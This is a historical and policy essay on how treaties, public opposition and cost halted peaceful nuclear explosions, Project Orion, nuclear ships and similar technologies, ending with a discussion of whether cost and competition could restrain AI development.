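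## Treaties that stopped nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

A government can reverse a refusal to cover a risk more easily than it can take back a promise to other governments. From 1963 onwards, governments made such promises about peaceful nuclear explosions in a series of treaties. The diplomats who wrote the treaties cared mainly about weapons, but they also had to deal with explosions meant to dig harbours or increase the flow from gas wells, because an exemption for peaceful explosions would have weakened any limit on weapons tests.

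### Why a peaceful explosion is hard to exempt

Anyone who digs with a nuclear explosive also learns something about bombs. Timerbaev (2007), a former Soviet negotiator, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that peaceful nuclear explosives and nuclear weapons are essentially the same. Each releases an enormous amount of energy from a device small and light enough to deliver as a weapon. A country that had promised to stop testing weapons could therefore explode a new design under a dry riverbed, measure its yield and claim that the purpose was to build a reservoir.

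The Soviet government raised this objection soon after Plowshare began. At a United Nations conference in September 1958, Nordyke recounts, the chief Soviet delegate called such explosions a "cover" for avoiding a halt to bomb tests. He had some grounds for suspicion. Edward Teller, Plowshare's best-known promoter, also led a group of American weapons scientists who opposed a test ban. Johnson writes in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that they published studies of how a country could hide an underground test. Negotiators worried in particular that a large cavity in salt would muffle the shock, and Plowshare's first blast, Gnome, made a cavity in salt. The United States invited every UN member to send observers, but the Soviet Union refused.

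Outsiders later had similar doubts about Soviet explosions. In 1969 and 1970 Soviet engineers fired three devices of 31 to 84 kilotons on a plateau near the Caspian Sea, and said they were studying craters for water storage. Newspapers have since reported, without confirmation, that the real purpose was to find a place to test very large weapons. Nordyke thinks this would fit the history of Soviet testing. Instruments could not have shown which purpose was the real one, because the same explosion would have served either.

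### Debris that crosses a border

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, after years of public anger about fallout. It bans every nuclear explosion in the air, underwater or in space, whatever its purpose, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The treaty allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them.

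This made little difference to the gas wells, because those explosions were thousands of feet down and stayed sealed. It affected digging more, because a blast that makes a crater always releases some radioactivity.

The *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) has equally authentic English and Russian texts, but they set different limits on the radioactive material that can cross a border. The English text forbids an explosion that causes "radioactive debris to be present" beyond the border. The Russian text refers to radioactive fallout that comes down there, which is looser because a cloud can drift over a neighbouring country without dropping anything measurable. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that Moscow took the clause to cover only particles, while Washington thought it also covered gases. The two sides had not discussed the wording before they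 signed.

The disagreement surfaced within eighteen months. On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union used a 140-kiloton explosive to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan. About a fifth of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and American and Japanese instruments detected some of it over Japan. The US government mistook the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked by accident, which shows how hard it was to tell peaceful explosions from weapons tests. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained, and the Soviet ambassador in effect denied that any debris had left the country.

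Washington soon had similar problems. In December 1970 an American weapons test called Baneberry split the ground and sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected radioactive particles from it. By then Washington and Moscow had settled into what a State Department official called a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise each other's leaks, though they continued to protest in private. The clause had no inspectors or penalties to enforce it, and neither government wanted a public argument that might turn people against all nuclear testing.

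The AEC had a third interpretation, which suited Plowshare. Pell writes that the agency thought debris violated the treaty only if radioactivity abroad exceeded internationally accepted health standards. Engineers could then comply by making cleaner explosives, and they conducted nine tests between 1963 and 1970 to develop one. According to Nordyke, each explosive of the final design would have released less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. On the strict English reading, even that much debris would have violated the treaty if an instrument across the border could detect it.

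The treaty did not stop American crater tests either. Five of Plowshare's six came after 1963, all in Nevada. The second of these, Palanquin, in April 1965, was only 4.3 kilotons and deeply buried, but it unexpectedly blew open a crater and sent debris about 8,000 feet into the air. The radiation was higher than its designers had predicted, and the cloud nearly reached Canada. The largest of the five was Schooner, a 30-kiloton explosion in wet rock in December 1968. Water in the rock turns to steam, which can help drive radioactivity out of the ground. Nordyke thinks water almost certainly increased the leak from the Soviet reservoir.

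### A canal across Central America

These tests were meant to prepare for a much larger project, a sea-level canal. When the 1956 Suez crisis closed the Suez Canal, Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wondered whether nuclear explosives could cut a new route. The idea soon moved to Central America, where the Panama Canal relies on locks. In September 1964, a year after the Senate had accepted the test ban, Congress authorised $17.5 million to study digging a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific by nuclear or conventional methods. Congress evidently did not think the treaty had ruled out nuclear excavation.

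The commission in charge considered routes through Panama, Colombia, Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Its fallout maps suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. The commission accepted the AEC's lenient interpretation of the treaty and was confident that engineers could keep the radioactivity insignificant.

Palanquin gave reason to doubt this. The Nevada test site is roughly 800 miles from Canada, and debris from that one small explosion travelled almost that far. Everywhere in Panama is within 100 miles of the sea or a foreign border, and debris over the open ocean is also outside a country's territory. Digging a canal would have required a long series of much larger explosions.

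In 1970 the commission advised the government not to plan "in the expectation that nuclear excavation technology will be available". The test ban treaty was one of several obstacles. The method was unproven at that scale, the evacuation would have been enormous, and Panama wanted to renegotiate the 1903 treaty under which the United States held the existing canal. Diplomats had drafted three new treaties by 1967, including one that would have allowed a sea-level canal, but neither country ratified them. Any of these difficulties might have stopped the project. Still, without the test ban, the commission would not have needed to argue about how much radioactivity could lawfully cross a border.

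The same clause then became an obstacle for the Soviet Union, whose engineers wanted to use several hundred nuclear explosives to dig a canal that would carry water from northern rivers towards the Caspian Sea. They tested the idea in 1971 with three 15-kiloton devices, and the United States and Sweden detected the debris and protested. Nordyke writes that even under the looser Russian wording of the treaty, the full canal would have required an "understanding" with the United States, or perhaps a change to the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted technical talks with the Americans in the early 1970s partly to reach such an understanding. But the American canal commission had already reported, so the United States had no similar project of its own and little reason to help.

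### Orion, the spacecraft the treaty made illegal

The 1963 treaty clearly prohibited Project Orion, a spacecraft design that American physicists and engineers began work on in 1958. The spacecraft would drop small nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts. A thick plate at the back would take the force of each explosion, and giant shock absorbers would smooth the impacts into a steady push. In principle, it could have carried far heavier loads to the planets than chemical rockets could. In 1959, the team flew a small model a short distance using ordinary explosives.

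Orion needed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or in space, and the treaty forbade both. Yet the project continued for more than a year after the treaty took effect. In a 1965 article in *Science*, Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on the design, blamed the project's end on the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban, and the scientific community as a whole. The military had no clear use for such a ship, and NASA had committed itself to chemical rockets.

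Dyson had a motive to blame politics rather than engineering, but he is more credible than most champions of a cancelled project because he had supported the test ban himself. Nobody had ever flown a craft powered by nuclear explosions, so Orion was still untested when it ended. Even if NASA and the Air Force had wanted it badly, they would have needed to change the treaty before they could find out whether it worked. The treaty therefore had a real effect, though it is impossible to say whether they would have tried to test Orion without it.

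### A promise to share the benefits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them or any "other nuclear explosive devices", which ruled out making their own devices to dig canals. Some objected that this would deny them a useful technology, so Article V committed the treaty's members to make the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions available to these countries. A nuclear-armed country would bring its own device, fire it under international observation and keep whatever it learned about the design to itself. It was to charge as little as possible, and nothing for the cost of research.

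This was a sensible way to offer the service without sharing the knowledge. It also required almost nothing of the nuclear powers, because no country ever received such an explosion. If the technology had turned out to be cheap and popular, they would have had to either supply it around the world or break their promise.

India did not join the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan and called it a peaceful explosion. The test broke no test ban because it was underground, but few foreign governments accepted India's description. The plutonium came from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said the device had been a bomb. The test gave the objection raised in 1958 a real example, which diplomats were still citing when they negotiated a complete ban in the 1990s.

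### The 150-kiloton limit

Less than seven weeks after India's explosion, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They reached that figure by bargaining. Timerbaev heard from an American official that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign-policy adviser, had pushed the number down. By then, both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so neither needed very large tests as much as before.

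A limit on weapons tests would mean little if either country could set off a 500-kiloton explosion and claim it was for digging a canal. The two governments therefore agreed to negotiate separately about peaceful explosions. The weapons treaty had taken about three weeks to draft, but the treaty on peaceful explosions took a year and a half. President Ford and Brezhnev signed it on 28 May 1976.

The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited any single explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit the two countries had agreed for weapons tests. A group of explosions could total up to 1.5 megatons, as long as the other country could check that each one stayed within 150 kilotons. Checking was difficult because a given explosion shakes the ground more strongly in hard rock than in soft. At a known test site, scientists could allow for the geology,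 but a peaceful explosion might take place anywhere. So if the planned total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other country had the right to send observers. They could take measurements at the site but could not examine the explosive or ask how it worked.

Even this could not establish what an explosion was for, so the negotiators resorted to classifying explosions by location. Any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any elsewhere counted as peaceful. Timerbaev concedes that a country could still have hidden a weapons test among its peaceful explosions. The rule only ensured that it would gain no extra yield by doing so.

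The limits hardly constrained the United States. Plowshare's most powerful explosion, Sedan, was below 150 kilotons, as each of the Wagon Wheel explosives would have been, and the programme had conducted no explosions since 1973. Timerbaev writes that the talks were in effect only about Soviet explosions, because the Americans had already cut back their programme. Washington could therefore easily insist on strict terms that only the Soviet Union would have to follow.

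The limit on single explosions did not constrain the Soviet Union much either, since its largest peaceful explosion had been 140 kilotons. The limit on groups constrained it more. Soviet planners had talked of firing up to twenty explosives at once on their canal, with a total yield of as much as three megatons, so the treaty halved their largest planned blast. Soviet negotiators had held out for a group limit well above 150 kilotons because of the canal. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned the canal project, mainly over worries about the environment and the climate.

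The US Senate would not approve either treaty until the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure yields. Both countries kept to the limits in the meantime, though each sometimes asked whether the other had exceeded them. The treaties took effect on 11 December 1990. The rules on observers therefore became binding two years after the last peaceful explosion, which the Soviet Union carried out in 1988.

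### What Brezhnev offered in 1977

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain next tried to ban all nuclear tests. When talks began in 1977, the Soviet side wanted to keep its right to peaceful explosions, but that November Brezhnev offered to suspend them while a ban on weapons tests was in force. This was a bigger concession than any the Americans had made on the subject, because Soviet engineers were still using the explosions regularly.

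But it depended on a treaty, and the talks had failed by 1980, amid worsening relations and opposition from the American military and weapons laboratories. The Soviet programme continued until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government halted weapons tests and extended the halt to peaceful explosions. No treaty required this, though the government was seeking support for one.

Over these decades, governments' stated principles mostly shifted to suit their own programmes. The Soviet Union denounced peaceful nuclear explosions in 1958, when it had conducted none, but was defending them by 1974, after conducting many. By then the United States, which had invented the idea, wanted strict limits.

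### China gives way

When the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated a complete nuclear test ban between 1994 and 1996, China was the only one of its 38 members to insist on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, although it had never carried one out. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers be allowed to carry out such explosions, under strict international supervision.

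India responded with an amendment that would have extended the right to any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which meant India. Johnson, who reported on the talks for a group of disarmament organisations, thinks India wanted recognition as a nuclear power and hoped to embarrass China. Pakistan, though friendly with China, opposed any exemption because India might benefit.

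In February 1996 Iran suggested a compromise that would let a country carry out a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved its application. Several delegations liked the idea because they assumed that nobody would win such a vote. Campaigners warned that even an unused exemption could keep research on nuclear devices going. An applicant would have to show that its explosion had no military value, so weapons laboratories could claim that they needed to keep designing devices until they found one that qualified. Johnson, who opposed the exemption, credits this argument with turning a growing number of governments against Iran's plan.

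On 6 June 1996 Sha announced that China would accept a "temporary ban", the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests*. He wanted a later conference to reconsider the question. Two days later China tested a nuclear weapon.

The other delegations welcomed the shift but did not want the exemption in any form. On 13 June, Canada's ambassador warned that merely mentioning peaceful explosions in the treaty would give the idea "renewed and updated formal recognition", according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). He suggested China put its views in a separate statement. Japan said opposition to the exemption was nearly unanimous. Within about two weeks, however, Canada had helped China write a version everyone could accept.

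China may never have cared much about peaceful explosions. Most delegations at first assumed that it would trade away its demand to allow them. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* names two issues on which China held firm near the end: inspections, and which countries would have to join before the treaty took effect. Peaceful explosions were not one of them. Johnson, however, thinks that by June China had staked so much prestige on the demand that it could have wrecked the treaty. Either way, negotiators persuaded China to give up an option it was still publicly defending, something the 1976 treaty had not required of the United States.

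### What it would take to reopen the question

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The compromise with China is in Article VIII, which the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) prints with the rest of the text. A country that wanted to carry out a peaceful explosion would have to go through these steps:

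1. It waits for a review conference, normally ten years after the treaty takes effect, and asks the conference to consider the idea.
2. The conference agrees by consensus that such explosions may be permitted, and starts work on an amendment that would rule out any military benefit.
3. A separate amendment conference adopts the change. More than half of all members must vote for it, and none may vote against.
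4. Every country that voted in favour ratifies the amendment.

A single member could block the request at the second or third step. China could say that peaceful nuclear explosions remained possible, while everyone else could be confident that no request would be approved.

The first step cannot yet begin, because the treaty is not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. All 44 listed countries, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks, must ratify it first. At the end of 2008, nine of them had not ratified, including the United States and China, and three of those had not even signed. Indonesia has since ratified, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Under the general law of treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified should avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear it will not join. That duty is weaker than the duties of full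 membership, and the treaty's inspectors cannot yet demand to visit a suspicious site.

A repeat of the Rulison blast, sealed underground and well within the yield limit, would break neither the 1963 treaty nor the 1976 one. The treaties therefore did almost nothing to stop Plowshare's gas wells. They did more to stop the cratering projects and Orion, though those faced other obstacles too.

A treaty can still matter after a project has ended for other reasons, because it changes what reviving the project would require. When the American government left Plowshare tests out of its budget in 1973, it could have restored the money a year later. If the complete ban were in force, a future government with a better explosive and a shortage of gas would need the consent of every other member to resume the explosions, including countries with nothing to gain.

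A country could also withdraw from the 1963 treaty with three months' notice, or from the 1996 treaty with six, if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. But neither treaty lets a country withdraw only from the part about peaceful explosions. A government that wanted to use explosions only to extract natural gas would also have to leave the ban on weapons tests, and its rivals would probably prepare to do the same.

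## Which causes did the work, and how long the refusals lasted

Plowshare ran into disappointing wells, a promising rival method and angry neighbours within a few years, so its history alone cannot show which mattered most. The Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions allows a rough comparison. Soviet engineers had much the same technology, and their government had signed the same early treaties. But the programme was secret, government ministries paid for it, and people who lived near the explosions had little chance to object.

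### The same explosives without the protesters

By Nordyke's count, the Soviet Union carried out 122 peaceful nuclear explosions at 115 sites between 1965 and 1988, compared with four outside the Nevada test site under the American Plowshare program. Soviet engineers tried 13 applications, and five reached industrial use.

The most common use was deep seismic sounding, which took 39 nuclear explosions. Geologists set out hundreds of seismometers in a line up to 4,000 kilometres long, and engineers usually fired three or four devices along it. Shock waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so their arrival times gave a picture of the Earth down to 200 or 300 kilometres, compared with about 35 kilometres for surveys with chemical explosives. The Russian atomic energy ministry says the nuclear surveys helped confirm about twenty gas deposits in Siberia.

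Engineers also used nuclear explosions to close runaway gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and wasted enough gas each day to supply a large city. In 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed within about 35 metres of the well, deep underground, and set off a 30-kiloton device in it. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. They sealed three more wells this way by 1972, but a fifth attempt failed in 1981, perhaps because nobody knew exactly where the well ran. Nordyke thinks conventional methods available in the United States might have closed the same wells, so the nuclear method may have been valuable partly because the engineers lacked a substitute.

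The results in salt were more mixed. The Soviet gas industry wanted to use the open cavities that explosions leave in salt to store gas condensate, a valuable mixture of light hydrocarbons. The condensate from its big southern fields contained hydrogen sulphide, which corrodes ordinary steel tanks. Three large projects created 23 cavities, and the two cavities near Orenburg stayed in use for nearly twenty years. But water leaked into six of the 23. Near Astrakhan, the salt squeezed the empty cavities until some had lost 40 per cent of their volume and cracked. Most of the radioactivity ends up in a pool of hardened salt on the cavity floor, which water can dissolve to form radioactive brine. According to official accounts, none of this brine has reached the surface, but another published report describes radioactive springs.

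Digging with nuclear explosives went worse. Planners estimated that the explosives would cut the cost of the Kama-Pechora canal towards the Caspian Sea by a factor of two or three. The 1971 Taiga test for the canal made a trench 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep, because its waterlogged sides slumped. More than half of the stretch the engineers wanted to blast ran through similar ground. Officials kept defending the canal for years before they gave it up.

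### How much the lack of protest explains

Local people seldom knew about the nuclear explosions. In 1979 engineers set off a small device in a Ukrainian coal mine, hoping to prevent deadly bursts of gas and rock, and did not tell the residents. Engineers had also fired two devices at an oil field near Perm in 1969. A Russian scientist reported that contamination there had spread to about 65 production wells by the late 1980s, and regional refineries refused the oil.

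The comparison suggests that protest, and the laws that gave protesters a hearing, hindered Plowshare considerably. American companies could expect trouble at each new site, while Soviet ministries went to 115 sites without needing anyone's consent. But the comparison doesn't establish that protest ended Plowshare, because the two countries differed in other ways. Soviet ministries did not have to earn a return for investors. The explosions at the main Soviet gas project also worked two to three times as well as the American ones, probably because the Soviet gas lay in limestone and dolomite, while the American gas lay mostly in shale.

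Several Soviet applications also stalled without protest. Two explosions created deep disposal wells for industrial waste, and one had taken more than 23 million cubic metres by 1993, yet no ministry asked for a third. At several oil fields the explosions raised output by 40 to 80 per cent over the forecasts, but the industry never adopted the method widely. Nordyke blames this partly on the public's refusal to accept radioactive products, which is hard to believe because the public was barely aware of the programme until the late 1980s. His other explanation, the need for a great many sites, is more convincing. James Schlesinger, at the AEC, had pointed out the same problem in 1971.

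It is also unclear what part the public played in ending the programme. The government suspended peaceful explosions during a moratorium on weapons tests in 1985 and 1986, resumed them in 1987, and stopped for good with the moratorium of 1989. At about the same time, Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, allowed newspapers to publish lists of the sites, so diplomacy and public anger coincided. The ministries also had less to lose by then, because the last explosions for the big storage projects had taken place in 1984.

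### The causes, case by case

In the table, a cause is "decisive" if the technology would probably have lasted longer without it, "contributing" if it added to the difficulties or brought the end nearer, and "absent" if it had little visible effect. These grades are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

| Case | Cost and substitutes | Public opposition | Liability and insurance | Consumer law | Treaties |
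|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gas wells | Decisive: the wells lost money, and hydraulic fracturing looked at least as cheap | Contributing: residents fought Wagon Wheel, and companies expected more resistance | Absent: the government settled claims, and Colorado's rule came after the last blast | Contributing: the AEC had no rules for licensing the sale of gas with tritium in it | Absent: sealed underground blasts were legal |
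| US harbours and canals | Contributing: the Alaskan harbour had little use, and nobody had proved the method at canal scale | Contributing: villagers and biologists stalled Chariot | Absent: no project got far enough | Absent: there was no product to sell | Contributing: the 1963 treaty restricted debris across borders |
| Soviet explosions | Contributing: cavities flooded, and ministries did not repeat several uses | Contributing at most: open protest came only near the end | Absent: the state carried its own risk | Absent: ministries were their own customers | Decisive: the government stopped in order to promote a test ban |
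| Nuclear aircraft | Decisive: missiles did the job better | Absent: no campaign affected it | Contributing: a dispute over indemnity delayed tests by 18 months | Absent: it was a military project | Absent: none applied |
| Merchant ships | Decisive: oil was far cheaper | Contributing: fishermen shut the *Mutsu* out of its port | Contributing: many ports wanted guarantees that only governments could give | Absent: freight customers faced no such rules | Absent: the 1962 liability convention never took effect |
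| Radium medicines | Contributing: the Depression probably cut sales | Contributing: Byers's death made them notorious | Absent: the main lawsuits concerned factory work | Probably decisive: regulators barred the health claims | Absent: none applied |
| Radium paint | Decisive: tritium and promethium replaced it | Contributing: newspapers kept up pressure for safer work | Contributing: early settlements helped end lip-pointing | Absent: limits covered workers' exposure, not sales | Absent: none applied |

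Cost was most often the deciding cause, though part of it was spending to protect people. Liability was never decisive. Governments took on the liability risk for most of the nuclear projects, and most of the dial painters received no compensation. No treaty in force was decisive either, because the Soviet government stopped its nuclear explosions to win support for a treaty that did not yet exist.

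Most of these cases are weak evidence that societies can hold back. A case counts as restraint only if the technology worked, somebody expected to gain from it, and concern for other people helped stop it. The nuclear-powered aircraft never flew on its reactor, and concern for outsiders had little to do with the project's end. Radithor cured nothing, so its customers gave up nothing of value. Its seller did lose a very profitable business, which is some evidence that regulators can overcome a firm's self-interest. Radium paint worked, and manufacturers kept using it until they had an equally good substitute.

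The gas wells and the *Savannah* meet all three conditions, but they were hardly worth having because cheaper alternatives were expected. A sea-level canal would have been worth much more, but nobody had shown that nuclear explosives could dig one. The Soviet programme is therefore the best example of the seven, because a government gave up a tool that its own ministries had found useful, although they had already done much of the work they wanted it for.

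### Refusals with more at stake

A sceptic could reasonably say that this evidence shows only that people give up things they do not much want. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* partly answers this objection, drawing on studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger of three technologies that seem to have been far more valuable. It warns that some of its conclusions are speculative.

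Nuclear power is the closest to the older cases. AI Impacts estimates that refusing or restricting it has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths, and that safety oversight has raised the cost of building an American plant tenfold. At first, plants got cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further building. Someone who looked only at today's price would conclude that nuclear power had failed in the market. AI Impacts' figures suggest that the loss from restricting it is not always small, though Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil may be right that many countries lost little.

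In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which is quicker than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The main obstacle was medical ethics, which review boards enforce. The refusal was never complete, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

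Geoengineering has the largest estimated value. Reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and campaign groups have effectively prevented much of the research. It also has the least proof that it works. Opponents of experiments cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but that evidence is hard to get without experiments.

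Cost and substitutes explain much less here than for Plowshare or the *Savannah*. AI Impacts gives more weight to social norms, particularly when a regulator can enforce them. A company that defied its regulator would lose its reputation as well as its licence. Regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well, so they have reason to be strict even when delay is very expensive. The AEC had the opposite incentive because it was promoting Plowshare.

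AI Impacts is most unsure about who would have received the money. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have sold more doses by finishing a month or two earlier, and no single company could collect most of the benefit of a cooler planet. The group cannot say whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. These cases are therefore good evidence that societies can forgo large benefits that would be spread thinly, but weaker evidence that they would forgo a prize that one firm or government could keep for itself.

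### Explosions that have not come back

The taboo on geoengineering research weakened quickly once the editor of a major climate journal defied it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Peaceful nuclear explosions have been harder to revive. No country has carried one out since 1988, although some Russian scientists tried to.

In 1991 news reports described a company called Chetek, reportedly founded by scientists from a Soviet weapons laboratory. According to Nordyke, its main proposal was to stack chemical weapons around a nuclear device in a tunnel and vaporise them. Russia had about 50,000 tons of these weapons and, it seems, no working plant to destroy them, so this was a better use for a nuclear explosion than most of Plowshare's. Chetek wanted to demonstrate the method on 20 tons in the spring of 1992, on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya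 Zemlya. It failed to get the government to suspend the moratorium on nuclear tests, and by the end of 1993 the company seemed to have disappeared.

The moratorium therefore held against an offer with real attractions. But a government with no moratorium might have refused too, because a weaker explosion than expected could have released enormous quantities of poison instead of destroying it.

### Project Pluto and the Burevestnik

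The United States began work on a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Project Pluto, in 1957. A reactor would heat air drawn in at the front, and the hot air would rush out of the back and push the missile forward. The missile would burn no fuel, so its range would be almost unlimited. Engineers ran the engine successfully on the ground, but the government cancelled the project in 1964.

*Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns. The unshielded reactor leaked radiation, and a test flight might have exposed populated areas to it. Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025) calls the project too risky to be worthwhile. That description is also consistent with another reason, that the United States already had long-range missiles that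 could reach the same targets.

Russia announced its own version, the Burevestnik, in 2018. An explosion during a test the next year killed at least seven people. The Russian military said the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, roughly the speed of an airliner. *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Norwegian military intelligence, which had watched from a distance, confirmed that the flight took place. In August 2026 Russian ships and aircraft were gathering around Novaya Zemlya again, apparently for more tests.

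Russia says it reopened the question because of American missile defence. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that had limited such defences, and President Putin presented the Burevestnik as a way to evade them. CSIS doubts this explanation, because Putin said in 2001 that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia, and because Russia's ordinary missiles can still reach the United States. CSIS thinks he wants to frighten American decision-makers. Chris Spedding, a researcher who studied the missile for a British security think tank, told Scientific American that once detected, it should be as easy to shoot down as any other cruise missile.

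The idea may therefore be no more useful than it was in 1964. It came back because a different government wanted the missile and was willing to accept the danger. No treaty prohibited it, since the 1963 test ban covers nuclear explosions and not reactors. The American refusal has lasted more than sixty years, but it never bound anyone else. This roughly fits Bostrom's completion conjecture, and it also shows that a technology can come back without becoming much more valuable.

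### New rules for nuclear merchant ships

Nuclear merchant ships disappeared mainly because oil was cheap, but climate policy has since changed what shipowners want from a fuel. The IMO's safety code for such ships, adopted in 1981 and never amended, covers only early pressurised water reactor designs. Because these reactors operate at high pressure, they need a large emergency zone, which has kept commercial insurers and ports away.

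In April 2025, South Korea, the United States and five international bodies, including those for shipowners, naval architects and transport workers, asked the IMO to rewrite the code. Their submission, *Revision of the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships* (2025), gives two main reasons. The first is that shipowners need ships that emit no greenhouse gases, which was not a concern when the *Savannah* left service in 1970. The second is that engineers are developing reactors that run at low pressure and have built-in safety features. These would need only a small emergency zone, which might satisfy insurers and ports. Some would run longer on one load of fuel, leaving ports with less nuclear waste to handle, or none.

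Some of the organizations behind the request represent industries that would benefit from nuclear ships. The reactors are not yet on the market but are expected by about 2030, according to the submission.

The IMO's safety committee formally assigned the revision of the safety code for nuclear-powered ships on 26 June 2025 (Brookes Bell, *IMO Agrees Major Revision of Safety Code for Nuclear-Powered Ships*, 2025). In January 2026 a sub-committee drew up a work plan, which was to go to the safety committee for approval in May (IMO, *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026*, 2026). The plan is to adopt the new code in 2030, but that date may change (Air Freight News, *IMO advances plan to update regulations for nuclear ships*, 2026).

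A new code would remove one obstacle, but it would not make the ships profitable. If governments do not make burning oil at sea expensive, or if another clean fuel turns out to be cheaper, an owner in the 2030s will face much the same financial calculation as the operators of the *Savannah*.

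## Whether cost and competition can restrain AI

The owner of a nuclear merchant ship has to recover the price of the reactor from that one ship's cargo. An AI company can spread the cost of training a model over all its customers, and each new customer adds little to the total. Cost is therefore a weaker restraint on AI, though it decided more of the nuclear and radium cases than any other cause.

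But those cases were particular uses of nuclear technology. Navies kept their reactors, and electricity companies kept running nuclear power stations, after the gas wells and the *Savannah* had failed. The right comparison is therefore with particular uses of AI, such as an app that makes videos, and cost has already ended a few such uses.

### One more well, one more user

Every nuclear gas well needed its own hole and explosives, and the explosives alone made up about half of the investment. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Inferse's catalogue *Open-Weight Models in 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at ten cents per million input tokens, so feeding it a 100,000-word novel costs little more than a cent. The strongest models cost far more, but still much less than a person's time for most of the work they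 can do.

The large expense comes earlier, in chips and data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The third-quarter spending works out to about $2.3 billion a day. The entire nuclear aircraft programme cost $1,040 million over fifteen years, perhaps $12 billion in today's money. These four companies now spend that much in less than a week.

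Once a company has paid for the chips, it has a reason to find more uses for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them, so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. Plowshare's backers, by contrast, could stop after any blast without paying for the next one.

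Unlike nuclear projects, AI also mostly does not depend on particular sites. Some neighbours have refused data centres, but a company can usually serve the same customers from another location. In this respect AI is closer to the gas field, which could lose a few wells, than to the canal, which needed every section.

### What made AI a harder case, even in 2022

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas names several features that seem to have helped people give up technologies. These include a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Maas thinks AI has these features only weakly or not at all, and that it also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

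Maas published the essay in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the point about profitable products has become much stronger since. Plowshare carried out 27 tests and never sold any gas. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year before. For each dollar it spent on computing, it earned less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and the sales help persuade investors to fund that work.

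OpenAI's finances are weaker. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 per cent below what the company had expected. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. If OpenAI failed, though, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google.

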